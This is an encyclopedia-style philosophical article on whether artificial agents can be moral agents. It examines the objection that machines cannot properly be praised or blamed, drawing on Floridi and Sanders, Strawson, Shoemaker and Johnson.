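# The lack-of-responsibility objection to artificial moral agents

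## Moral agents, artificial agents, praise and blame

In the ethics of computing, the lack-of-responsibility objection is the argument that artificial systems are not moral agents (things that can do right and wrong) because nobody can properly praise or blame them for what they do. It is an objection to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that a thing can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and that some programs and machines are moral agents of this kind.

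A moral agent is something that can do right or wrong. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, or can benefit in a way that matters morally. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient. A father who leaves his newborn out in the cold wrongs it, and a midwife who warms it benefits it. On the ordinary view, nothing the newborn does is right or wrong. If it scratches its mother's face, it hurts her but doesn't wrong her. The two sides dispute whether a moral agent must also be open to praise and blame, so the definition has to leave that question open.

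Philosophers have disagreed about which beings are moral agents and which are moral patients. Kant and many Christian ethicists took agents and patients to be the same beings. Writers on animals and the environment have since extended the class of patients to creatures and even landscapes that can do no wrong themselves. Far fewer have asked whether the class of agents should grow too. The main exception is business ethics, where people speak of a company's obligations and wrongdoing, though they usually regard the human beings inside it as the real agents.

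### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose an infusion pump, a bedside machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, develops a software fault and delivers ten times the intended dose, killing the patient. The pump is causally responsible for the death because its fault caused it. A storm or a rusted bolt can be responsible in the same sense. The night nurse had role responsibility for checking the pump every hour, a duty that came with her post and existed before anything went wrong. The hospital may be legally liable, which means that a court can make it pay, in many legal systems without finding that anyone there behaved badly.

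To be morally responsible is to be properly open to praise or blame for what one has done. People may rightly blame the nurse if she skipped her checks to watch a film, but not if she made every check and the display showed the correct dose throughout, even though she switched on the pump and had the patient in her care.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers accept at least three conditions for moral responsibility: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could know and weigh the likely consequences, and acted freely. Computers make these conditions harder to apply. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years, and three of them eventually died. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient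 safety, that she didn't notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. They were considering how to divide blame among people, and whether a machine could also be to blame is a separate question that depends on what blaming is.

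### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Much of the later work on blame starts from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy. Strawson was responding to an old dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. One side feared that blame would be unjustified if determinism were true. The other replied that blame is a useful way of regulating behaviour and needs no deeper justification. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked what goes on between people when one injures or helps another.

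In Strawson's example, one man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, and another does so out of contempt. The pain may be equally sharp, but the victim will normally resent only the contemptuous act. Similarly, people feel gratitude for a benefit that someone intended, not for one they received by chance. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions, and they rest on a demand that others show some degree of regard. A bystander who makes the same demand on a stranger's behalf feels indignation, and someone who finds that he has failed to meet it himself feels guilt.

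Strawson then asked what leads people to drop their resentment, and he sorted the pleas into two groups, which later writers call excuses and exemptions. An excuse is a reason not to blame a responsible agent for a particular act, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative". A victim who accepts an excuse still thinks the man owes goodwill, and concludes only that this injury did not show a lack of it. An exemption is a reason not to treat something as a candidate for blame at all. Strawson's simplest example is "he's only a child", and he also included severe mental illness. He put "he wasn't himself" here as well, for people under abnormal strain, but thought such temporary cases much less important. In the hospital, a display showing the wrong dose gives the nurse an excuse but not an exemption, because it is no reason to stop regarding her as someone who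 can be at fault.

People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those they exempt, seeing them as people to manage, treat, cure or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude, and a person who takes it wholly can fight with the other but cannot quarrel with him. People can also take it towards a normal adult for a while, as a refuge from "the strains of involvement" or out of curiosity, so the attitude alone does not prove that its object is exempt.

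In the lecture notes *Free Will XI*, Holton describes the exempt person as "scarcely an agent". This goes further than Strawson, who wrote of an agent who is morally undeveloped or deranged. Such an agent still acts. A definition of exemption should not settle in advance whether someone who is no longer a candidate for blame is also no longer a moral agent.

### Three ways of holding someone responsible

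Even when an agent is a candidate for blame, "holding her responsible" can mean several things. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two of them, attributability and accountability, in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). Conduct is attributable to a person when it belongs to her as its agent, so that judging the conduct is also "appraisal of the individual as an adopter of ends" (quoted in the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). Accountability also covers what others may demand of her and do to her if she falls short.

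In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued for three kinds of moral responsibility. Suppose a nurse skips her checks because she finds the patient tiresome. Her conduct is attributable to her because it expresses callousness in her character. She is answerable because her colleagues can ask why she thought the checks not worth making and expect reasons. She is accountable because she is liable to blame or sanction, so the family may resent her and her employer may discipline her. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, says the three kinds evaluate character, judgment, and regard for others, respectively. Shoemaker separates them because a person may be responsible in one way and not in another, so that some responses to her are fitting and others are not. Some philosophers reject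 the division and hold that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

Floridi uses "accountability" differently from Watson and Shoemaker. For them, an accountable agent is one whom others may properly blame or sanction. For Floridi, an agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is morally good or evil, whether or not anyone could sensibly blame the agent. Accountability in Floridi's sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. A machine could therefore be accountable in his sense but not in theirs, and a reader who assumes their sense will misread him as saying that software can properly be blamed or sanctioned.

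### The claim that some machines are moral agents

Floridi and Sanders reach their thesis using a method borrowed from computer science. In their example, an eavesdropper hears three people discussing an unseen object. Anne, who may buy it, says that it has an anti-theft device and has had one owner. Ben, who tinkers, says that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says that its market value is stable but the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and each person describes it correctly through a different set of features.

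A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of which feature of the thing it represents. Anne's level might consist of security, storage and ownership history. If Delia attends to everything Anne and Ben attend to, her level is lower, meaning more concrete, than either of theirs. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes all descriptions equally good, because people can rank levels for a given purpose by how informative they are or how well they explain.

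The question "is this thing an agent?" then has no answer until someone fixes the level. At a very high level, where an agent is simply whatever produces an effect, a woman crossing a room and an earthquake both qualify. Floridi and Sanders think that too generous, and *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* adds three criteria:

- **Interactivity**: the thing and its surroundings can act upon each other.
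- **Autonomy**: the thing can change its state without that change being a direct response to its surroundings.
- **Adaptability**: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that to an observer at that level it appears to learn from experience.

A hospital thermostat that reads the room temperature and the patients' condition and switches a heater on and off is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. If it also changed state by itself and regulated its own criteria for operating, it would be all three, and therefore an artificial agent. Companies also qualify, as does an email filter that learns its user's preferences, if the observer cannot see its code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophers often use "autonomy" to mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives, whereas computer scientists tend to mean working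 through complex tasks for long periods without human intervention. The autonomy criterion here requires less than either, since a system only has to be able to change state by itself.

Adaptability depends most visibly on the level. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a matchbox machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, holding coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. He removes the bead for each move played after a loss, doubles it after a draw and quadruples it after a win. Given enough games, Menace stops losing. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that interacts and is autonomous but shows no sign of learning. Over a long tournament, an observer sees its way of choosing moves change, and at that level Menace is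 an agent. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees a fixed routine for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders regard the tournament view as the natural one for most modern software, since its users cannot access the code.

Floridi and Sanders add one principle to distinguish moral agents from other agents. An action is "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can perform such an action. Both conditions are necessary. An earthquake causes great harm but isn't an agent, because it fails the three criteria for agency. Menace may be an agent, but it ordinarily does nobody any good or evil. The principle doesn't specify whether goodness lies in outcomes or in intentions, because Floridi and Sanders intend it only to identify moral agents, not to evaluate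 them. They evaluate agents separately, using a threshold that a good agent's conduct stays within.

Their central case applies all this to a hospital ward. An observer watches two figures, H and W, through a security camera, at a level that includes the observables for the three criteria but nothing about what either figure is made of or what goes on inside it. Both respond to the patient in the bed by recording facts about her health. Both make flexible decisions, such as changing the temperature of the room. Both revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked and which have failed. In one version H kills the patient, and in the other W cures her. Each could have acted otherwise, and neither was merely following fixed instructions.

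One of the two agents, H and W, is a human being and the other is artificial. The initials presumably stand for "human" and "webbot", which would make the human the killer, but an observer at the chosen level cannot tell which is which. H and W meet the criteria for agency equally well, and the killing and the cure are plainly morally qualifiable. By the principle, then, both are moral agents. A critic who wants to count the human as a moral agent but not the machine has to name some feature that the level omits and show that moral agency requires it.

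## The objection, premise by premise

For those who press the lack-of-responsibility objection, the missing feature is openness to praise and blame. The camera shows that H and W respond, decide and learn. It doesn't show whether anyone could properly hold either of them responsible for the death or the cure. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A thing is a moral agent only if it is, in principle, open to praise and blame.
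2. No artificial agent is, in principle, open to praise and blame.
3. Therefore no artificial agent is a moral agent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, states it without numbering the premises and attributes both to his opponents. He rejects the first and grants most of the second, as he and Sanders had done nine years earlier in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. The book repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from that paper that Behdadi and Munthe (2020) quote in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*: artificial agents lack a psychological component, so we do not blame them, but we can rightly consider them sources of evil. Someone else might defend machines as moral agents by keeping the first premise and arguing that people can properly blame some machines.

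Floridi sees the objection as part of a longer argument: if the camera's level of abstraction were adequate, some artificial agents would be moral agents; none of them are; so the level is inadequate. He points out that this works only if the opponent can show that it is untenable to count some artificial agents as moral agents. Someone who just finds it absurd to call an email filter a moral agent has assumed what he needed to prove. The numbered argument avoids that fault. A person could accept either premise before deciding on the conclusion, because the first doesn't mention machines and the second doesn't mention moral agency.

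### Unfair or improper

People who say that nobody should hold a machine responsible may mean that doing so would be morally unfair or that it would be conceptually improper. Floridi separates these two readings, and the objection depends on which one its defenders mean.

Suppose W gives a patient penicillin and she dies of an allergic reaction because whoever filled in her chart left out the allergy. Blaming W would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to blame a doctor who had read the same chart. Floridi's own examples of grounds for calling blame unfair are a lack of information and the lack of an alternative. He dismisses the unfairness reading as irrelevant, since anything that meets the three criteria is interactive, autonomous and adaptable enough to qualify fairly. This is a little hasty, because W's general ability to gather information doesn't show that it knew about the allergy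 that night.

The unfairness reading fails because the doctor is still a moral agent when she pleads that the chart misled her, so the same plea can't show that W isn't one. The plea also has to be made separately for each act, since next week the chart may be correct and W may ignore it, whereas the second premise has to cover everything that any artificial agent ever does. "Unfair" is also an odd word for an objector who regards W as a piece of equipment, because people can be unfair only to someone they can wrong, and this objector presumably doesn't think that W can be wronged.

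On the other reading, blame doesn't apply to this sort of thing at all, so the question of fairness never comes up. Floridi adds that holding an agent responsible is improper in this way "given a specific description of the agent". Blame would also be out of place if we described H, the human being, purely as a mass of cells exchanging chemicals. But H can still be blamed, because it is also true that he is a man who knew what he was doing. An objector therefore has to claim that no accurate description of W would make blame apt.

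Only this claim of impropriety threatens the thesis that machines can be moral agents, and it does not do so on its own. Floridi starts from the impropriety of holding artificial agents responsible, and in the next sentence he writes of the impropriety of treating them as moral agents. These are different claims, and the objector needs the first premise to get from one to the other.

Floridi doesn't connect his distinction with Strawson's, but the two are close. The plea that blame would be unfair resembles an excuse, and the claim that blame would be improper resembles an exemption. The match isn't exact, because many of the people Strawson exempted are still growing into the practice of blame or have left it only temporarily. Blaming a small child for something beyond her years is harsh or premature, but seriously blaming a staircase shows a misunderstanding of what blame is. So the claim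 that blaming something is improper is stronger than the claim that it is exempt, and an objector who showed only that machines are exempt would still have to show that exempt beings are not moral agents.

### Versions that are too weak

Floridi concedes that it would be "ridiculous" to praise or blame an artificial agent, and he remarks that nobody scolds a phone app. The remark is true, but as an objection it only describes a habit. People swear at printers too, and that doesn't make printers responsible. Many apps also aren't artificial agents. A torch app, for example, doesn't qualify because it learns nothing from experience.

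The objection gets little support from the fact that words such as "guilty" sound wrong when applied to a machine. Floridi describes the vocabulary of responsibility as "soaked through with anthropocentrism". People developed it for human purposes, such as bringing up children and preparing for an afterlife, so its sounding odd elsewhere is at most weak evidence that it doesn't apply.

Another weak version of the objection appeals to the fact that scolding an app does no good. But people can deserve blame even when blaming them does no good. A swindler who dies before anyone discovers his fraud is still to blame for it. The objector needs to show that blaming an app is unwarranted, not just useless.

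People also say that the blame belongs to whoever designed the machine or switched it on. Often it does, but a programmer's guilt would not prove that the program is innocent, let alone that it could never be guilty. Soldiers who carry out a massacre, for example, are still to blame even if an officer ordered it.

### The strongest version

A careful objector grants that W meets the three criteria for agency (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) and that it really did cause the cure. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on Floridi's work with Sanders, criticises these criteria themselves, but this objector accepts that a moral agent must meet them. He denies that they are enough and adds a fourth condition, responsibility. Artificial agents fail it, he argues, and so remain "mere efficient causes", as Floridi puts it on his opponents' behalf. In terminology that comes from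 Aristotle, an efficient cause is whatever brings about a change, as frost does when it bursts a pipe. W is a far more complicated cause than frost, but the objector doesn't think complexity turns a cause into a wrongdoer.

Unlike the other three conditions, the fourth can't be checked by observation alone. We can observe a thing responding or changing its methods. We can also observe a visitor shouting at W, but not whether the shouting was appropriate. If W isn't open to blame, it must lack some other feature, and the objector needs to say which one. He can still be right before he does, just as a person can know that a mushroom is poisonous without knowing the chemistry.

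Floridi puts the condition most clearly when he says that a thing is a moral agent only if it could in principle stand trial. He also calls such a thing "prescriptively assessable in principle", meaning that people could judge it by what it ought to have done. The formula works because a trial differs from an accident inquiry. After a train crash, investigators may establish why a signal failed and tell the railway what to change. They may well call the signal defective, but they don't charge it or hear its defence. A court charges a defendant and hears his defence because it regards him as someone who owed something to others and may have failed to give it. According to the objector, investigators could examine W in this way, but W could never stand trial.

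The trial is a figure of speech, and it is misleading if taken literally. A friend who forgets a birthday is open to blame, but no court will hear the case. Companies do appear in court as defendants, and Floridi counts them among artificial agents, so an objector who meant real trials would have to admit that some artificial agents can stand trial. The objector could answer that a company's trial is really about the people inside it, or could restrict the second premise to machines and programs. The trial metaphor also leaves out praise, since nobody stands trial for saving a life. The first premise concerns both praise and blame, so it also requires that a moral agent be able to earn credit.

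The objector then claims, in Floridi's statement of the view, that identifying something as a moral agent without responsibility is "empty". Suppose this time that W killed the patient. A technician reports that W caused the death by a flexible decision based on earlier cases, that the death was a terrible thing, and that the hospital must take W off the ward until someone has repaired it. A philosopher adds that W is a moral agent. It is hard to see what new reason to act this gives the family. They shouldn't resent W or demand an apology from it, because Floridi agrees that blaming it would be ridiculous, and the technician's report already gave sufficient reason for the repair.

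When engineers alter a machine so that it no longer causes evil, Floridi writes, they are not punishing it, any more than people punish a river by building higher banks. But he doesn't call the river a moral agent. If we should respond to a dangerous machine as we do to a dangerous river, the objector can ask why only the machine counts as a moral agent. Floridi would answer that the river isn't an agent because it fails the criteria that the machine meets. That explains the word "agent", but "moral" then adds only that the machine can do good or harm, which is also true of the river.

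Other labels exist for things that affect people for good or ill without being answerable for it. Brey (2014) calls the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and offers an ethics based on this idea as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. An objector could adopt his term and describe everything that matters about W without calling it a moral agent.

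Floridi's use of the label has some meaning, since his definition separates W from the river, and both from Menace playing noughts and crosses. The charge of emptiness is more plausible if it means that the label makes no difference to how anyone should respond morally to the thing that bears it. Behdadi and Munthe find a related problem in the work of Anderson and Anderson, who hold that a machine could do the morally correct thing, and justify it, without being responsible. On Behdadi and Munthe's reading, such a machine might also do something evil although nobody could attribute the evil to it. That conflicts with the ordinary idea that a moral agent who is the source of a wrongful act has done wrong. Behdadi and Munthe think that Floridi and Sanders avoid this result, because their view lets people attribute the evil to the machine without blaming it. The objector will ask what this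 attribution means if nobody may ever hold the evil against the machine.

### Why the quick reply fails

Many readers will immediately think the objection confuses identifying who did something with judging them for it. A detective works out who fired the shot, and a court decides whether that person is guilty. The objector would then be wrong to conclude that nobody can identify W as the moral source of the death just because nobody can judge it.

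Floridi states the objector's reply, "There is no confusion," and then rejects it. The trial formula concerns whether W could be a defendant at all. A defendant may be innocent, but it makes no sense to call something a defendant if it could be neither guilty nor innocent. The objector thinks "moral agent" works the same way. He distinguishes identification from evaluation but sees no point in identifying a moral agent where evaluation is impossible. The charge of confusion would be fair if he had instead argued that W is not a moral agent because it is not to blame for the death, which would be like arguing that an acquitted man was never a defendant.

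Floridi calls equating moral agents with things open to blame a "shortcut". If all and only moral agents are open to blame, people may as well use the two expressions interchangeably. He thinks the real mistake is the assumption behind the shortcut, which he names the juridical fallacy, that all moral assessment comes down to assigning responsibility. He therefore disagrees with the first premise itself, and he can't win that argument just by repeating a distinction his opponent already accepts.

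A subtler form of the quick reply relies on the claim that a moral agent need not be morally responsible. Behdadi and Munthe call this the standard notion in discussions of moral agency and note that some defenders of artificial moral agents use it. But they also write that moral agency makes someone eligible for praise or blame. The doctor with the faulty chart fits both statements, because she is eligible for blame in general but not responsible for this death. W isn't eligible for blame at all, if Floridi is right that blaming it would always be ridiculous. An agent whom people could never properly blame for anything departs much further from ordinary thinking than one who happens to be innocent, and the standard notion doesn't support the idea of such an agent.

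### What "in principle" covers

The first premise needs the words "in principle" because without them it would be false of most people while they sleep. A sleeping woman can't answer an accusation or feel guilty, but she is still a moral agent, and her sister could be right to blame her at that moment for what she said at dinner. She still has the capacities that blame requires, and she could use them if her sister woke her.

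An agent is open to blame in principle if it can be blamed for some of its conduct, even if it is innocent on any given occasion. Few people would blame a bank clerk who empties the till because a robber is pointing a gun at him. He could still stand trial, but his lawyer would plead that he had no real choice, and a sensible court would acquit him. If he pockets a banknote the next day, with nobody threatening him, he has no such defence.

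A seven-year-old is a harder case. In most countries she is too young for a criminal court, but her father may properly blame her for lying about a broken cup. He could not sensibly blame her for misjudging the terms of a mortgage. Whether she is open to blame "in principle" has to depend on capacities she already has. If future capacities counted, newborns would satisfy the condition just as well as adults, yet a newborn is only a moral patient. The child's present capacities are partial, so the objector should allow that someone can be a moral agent in some matters before she is one in others. He can allow this without giving up either premise.

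Suppose a nurse works out a dose on a pocket calculator, and a fault makes it display the wrong figure. Nobody can make the calculator answerable by waking it or taking away a gun, and it isn't already answerable for simpler conduct, as the child is for a lie. An engineer might rebuild it into something that could understand a complaint and reply to it, but that would be a different machine.

These cases suggest defining a thing as open in principle to praise and blame if, with its current capacities, praise or blame would be apt for some of its conduct when it is awake, informed and free from threats. The woman and the clerk meet this condition, the child meets it for part of what she does, and the calculator doesn't meet it.

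W is harder to classify than a calculator because it can adapt, and perhaps an adaptable system could learn to understand a reproach. That possibility wouldn't make W a moral agent today, just as a newborn's potential to become a moral agent doesn't make it one now. But if such a system did learn to understand a reproach, we would have to reject the second premise.

### Present machines and possible ones

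"In principle" refers to what a given thing could answer for, not to which machines engineers might build one day. The calculator is not open to blame in principle, and building a robot that was open to blame wouldn't change that. The second premise can therefore make either a modest claim, that no existing artificial agent is open to praise and blame, or a sweeping one, that no artificial agent ever could be.

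The modest claim, that no existing machine meets the fourth condition, is enough to contradict Floridi, because he counts ordinary email filters as moral agents. But a single new machine could refute it, so its defenders have to check again whenever engineers build something of a new kind. A remark about the phone apps of 2013 is poor evidence about later machines. Floridi attributes the sweeping claim, that no machine could ever meet the condition, to his opponents when he writes that the fourth condition makes moral agents "necessarily human or superhuman". The condition itself doesn't mention human beings, so the objector needs a reason why nothing artificial could ever satisfy it to justify "necessarily".

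Even if blaming a machine is conceptually improper, and the concept of blame never changes, the impropriety may not be permanent. It applies only to machines that fit a certain description, and new machines may not fit it. Suppose that nobody can properly blame a thing that doesn't understand what others demand of it. That could be a truth about the concept of blame, but we would still have to examine a particular machine to learn whether it understands a demand.

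A different reason starts from the fact that people make machines. The philosopher Deborah Johnson, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, argues that however independently computer systems come to behave, they will be "the products (direct or indirect) of human behavior". Powers, whom they also quote, compares machines to children, who get their genes, which one could call their hardware and software, from their parents and get instructions from outside through their upbringing. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a rule strict enough to exclude machines because someone designed them would fail to distinguish them from human beings. The parallel is imperfect, since parents don't choose a child's genes in order to fix what it will do. But that is a difference in how much control the maker keeps, and some makers keep far more than others.

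Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, treat control as the central issue. They imagine a table that governs an agent's behaviour and ask whether the agent can modify it. If it can't, they argue, the designer's view of the system reveals a difference between the artificial agent and a human one. In their view, such an agent is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Floridi could accept much of this, because at the designer's level such a system, like Menace with its boxes open, isn't an artificial agent in his sense. Grodzinsky and her colleagues also hold the designer responsible when a system can transform itself, because the designer's constraints do much to direct the transformation. This is a reason to blame designers, but like the guilt of the officer who gave the order, it doesn't settle whether anyone else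 is open to blame.

Brey is more guarded. He allows that some advanced robots may come to deliberate about moral questions in ways that resemble how humans do, but he thinks they will probably still lack important features of full-blown human agents. This forecast could be correct even if a responsible machine is possible. An objector who only wants to deny that email filters and hospital machines are moral agents doesn't need to claim that responsible machines are impossible, and his case is much easier to defend without that claim.

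## Why it is ranked above the objections from goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi and Sanders expected critics to resist the case of H and W, and they thought five of the possible objections had some strength. In four of these, critics claim that the camera's level of abstraction leaves out something a moral agent must have: goals, intentional states, freedom or responsibility. In the fifth, critics ask whether enlarging the class of moral agents brings any real advantage. Floridi and Sanders credit only the objection from responsibility with "real strength". They made this ranking as defenders of artificial moral agents and never argued for it, so their reasons have to be inferred from how they deal with the other objections.

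### "It has no goals"

According to the teleological objection, W isn't a moral agent because it has no goals. Floridi and Sanders answer this in a few lines. Computer scientists already describe many systems by their goals, so an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the features the camera picks up, for example by recording whether each figure keeps changing its methods until the patient's fever falls. Both H and W do, so this doesn't help him tell which of them is human. Floridi and Sanders leave goals out anyway, because they want a description that also accounts for the good and harm that groups and institutions do.

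This answers the objection as stated, but a critic can say that steering towards a result is not the same as having a goal. The fever matters to H, perhaps because he is fond of the patient or afraid for his job, but it doesn't seem to matter to W. Similarly, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, argue that a system that screens job applicants or diagnoses illness may make decisions with serious moral consequences without understanding justice, harm or responsibility. They say such a system produces behaviour but doesn't perform acts. They may well be right, but the complaint that W doesn't want or understand anything is an objection about intentional states rather than goals.

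### "It has no intentional states"

In philosophy, an intentional state is one that is about something, such as a fear of dogs or of losing one's job, so "intentional" covers more than doing things on purpose. According to the intentional objection, a moral agent must mean or want to act as it does and be aware of what it is doing.

Floridi and Sanders reply that such states are "a nice but unnecessary condition". They argue that we could require them only if we had privileged access to the agent's mind, either a God's-eye view from outside or the kind of inner view that each person seems to have of himself. Neither is easy to guarantee in practice. So an observer should rely on what he can observe and ask whether the agent plays "the moral game". Whether it means to play, or knows that it is playing, matters only later, when people ask whether it is morally responsible. They add that a consequentialist,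 who judges conduct by its results, could regard human beings as moral agents even if they were described without any of their feelings or knowledge.

The point about access is weaker than it looks, because moral agency could require intentional states even if they are hard to observe. A witness lied only if he meant to deceive, though jurors have to infer this from evidence such as his letters and motives, and sometimes get it wrong. Floridi himself holds that an agent is morally responsible for what it did only if it had the right intentional states. If these were too hidden to help us decide who is a moral agent, the same would be true when we decide who is to blame. His reply therefore rests on the claim that intentional states bear on blame and not on moral agency, and the difficulty of observing them adds little.

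Consequentialists aren't much help either. They judge conduct by its results, but they also tell people what to do. Johnson observes in *Computer systems* (2006) that utilitarians urge people to choose their actions by a principle, and so presume that people can choose. Under a description that treats everyone as a zombie, nobody could follow that advice.

Critics have since applied the intentional objection to large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly drawing a likely next word. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) starts from the philosopher John Searle's account of intentionality, in which a belief has meaning for the person who holds it, while the states of some systems have only the meaning that others give them. A man who believes there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A sign reading "beware of the dog" may also be wrong, but only because people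 read it as a warning. In the same framework, moral responsibility is tied to praise and blame, and requires reasons, commitments and the ability to regard an act as one's own. Here, asking what a machine's states are about quickly leads to asking whether anyone can blame it.

Even a machine with real beliefs and wants might not be a moral agent. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a moral agent must be an intentional system, but that an intentional system need not be a moral agent. Infants and complex animals are the usual examples. A baby who screams for milk wants something but does no wrong. An objection based only on W's lack of wants would fail if engineers built a machine that had them, but someone who objected that nobody could properly blame W could still say that the new machine was no more open to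 blame than the baby.

### "It is not free"

Floridi and Sanders extend the same reply to freedom and to any other special inner state. They also argue that artificial agents are already free in the sense that matters here. Such agents are non-deterministic, meaning that more than one next state is possible from their current one. The agents also pass the practical test that people apply to one another, because they would have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Floridi and Sanders think the agents could have chosen differently, since they take in information and meet the three criteria for agency. On this view, W could have given the patient another drug, and we can say so without settling the dispute about determinism.

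Non-determinism is poor evidence of freedom. By Floridi's own account, a system typically looks non-deterministic because the chosen level of abstraction leaves out the variables that determine what it will do next. Many programs that seem to vary their behaviour at random use a number generator that would produce the same series again from the same starting value, so an engineer with the code and that value can predict the next move even though the user can't. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf make a similar point in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, where a difference between human and machine that the user can't see appears at the designer's level. Real chance would be little better as evidence, since a roulette ball could have landed on another number and still not be free.

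The practical test deserves more respect, because people use it. If a nurse says she had no alternative, her supervisor may ask whether the right drug was in the cupboard. But the test assumes that W makes choices. Meeting the three criteria shows that W can change its state and its rules, but not that any of those changes is a choice, and a critic who thinks W lacks intentional states will deny that any of them is.

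*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a fuller test, by which a system has free will in a practically useful sense if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Roughly, it must act on aims and beliefs, have more than one course open to it, and bring about what it does through its own intentions. The author thinks such free will is much less far-fetched for artificial systems than people might expect, but doesn't try to settle whether any present system qualifies. By this test, Floridi and Sanders have answered only part of the freedom objection, because they say a good deal about alternatives but nothing about intentional agency, which they have already set aside as unnecessary. To show that W was free in this fuller sense, they would first have to show that it had intentional states.

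### Reasons for the ranking

After answering the objections from goals, intentions and freedom, Floridi and Sanders say they can't see what more a thing needs to be a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They suspect that people who raise these objections really mean that nobody can hold the machine responsible.

One way to test this is to ask a critic why the missing feature matters. If a critic who says that W isn't free is asked what that has to do with whether W did wrong, he will probably say that W couldn't help it, which is a familiar reason for not blaming someone. The diagnosis fits him well, but it fits less well a critic who thinks that W hasn't acted at all. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma connects being an agent with doing something that counts as an act. He says that a dog can act, although it can't deliberate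 on reasons, while a tree grows leaves without performing an act. A critic who thinks that W is like the tree in this respect can object without mentioning blame.

The diagnosis doesn't eliminate the rival objections. One reason to still rank the responsibility objection above them is that a critic can state it without describing what goes on inside W. Floridi and Sanders can ask how he knows that W has no intentions, but if he says that it would be absurd to put W on trial, they can't dismiss the remark as guesswork about hidden states. This advantage lasts only until someone asks why the trial would be absurd, because the critic is then likely to mention understanding or intention.

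Another reason is that Floridi and Sanders readily concede the facts behind this objection. They agree that praising or blaming W would be ridiculous, whereas they insist that it can have goals and is free. The contrast with the objection from intentional states is less sharp. They call these states unnecessary, but they also say that artificial agents lack a psychological component, which concedes most of the facts behind that objection.

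They may also have conceded too much. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, which pools the results of psychological experiments, reports that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents without thinking they are conscious or free. When people hold such a system morally responsible, they also assign some of the responsibility to its users, programmers and manufacturers. So it is less obvious than Floridi suggests that people don't blame machines. But the experiments show only how people assign blame, and people may be wrong to blame machines.

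The best reason for the ranking is that Floridi and Sanders can't meet this objection by adding a feature to the description. When a critic asks for goals, they can add goals, since both H and W will pass. If they add openness to blame, H passes and W fails by their own admission, which gives the critic the difference he was asked to find. A camera can't record openness to blame, but Floridi and Sanders can hardly object on that ground, because they have already said how H and W would score. They have to show that a moral agent doesn't need to be open to blame, which means attacking the objection's first premise.

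### Johnson's five conditions

Johnson puts intention and freedom at the centre instead. She takes her conditions from an account of moral agency that she worked out with Powers, and she regards them as typical of contemporary action theory. Behaviour counts as action, and so as fit for moral evaluation, only if:

1. There is an agent with an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them must be an "intending to act".
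2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Johnson thinks computer systems easily meet the last four conditions. A computer's internal states cause changes to the pixels on its screen or to the state of another machine. These changes can affect a moral patient, as when a signal switches off somebody's life support. But she thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and even if people chose to call some of their states mental, none would be an intending to act.

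Johnson explains the intending to act with a story about two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, Mary. Each thinks Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her and sees a gun within reach. John picks up the gun and shoots, but Jack doesn't. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traces this difference to the men's freedom.

The story shows why she needs something more than beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't have it. Two copies of a learning program with the same data may also behave differently if they draw different random numbers. She wouldn't call that freedom, so she needs to say what John's intending has that a random draw lacks. She admits that this part of moral agency is "somewhat mysterious". She first says that non-deterministic computers aren't free in the way humans are, then says,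 more cautiously, that we can't know whether their non-determinism is like ours in the morally relevant respect. The cautious version is easier to defend, but it can't support her conclusion that computers are not moral agents and never can be. It also invites the complaint about privileged access, because by her own account nobody can check whether a computer meets her decisive condition.

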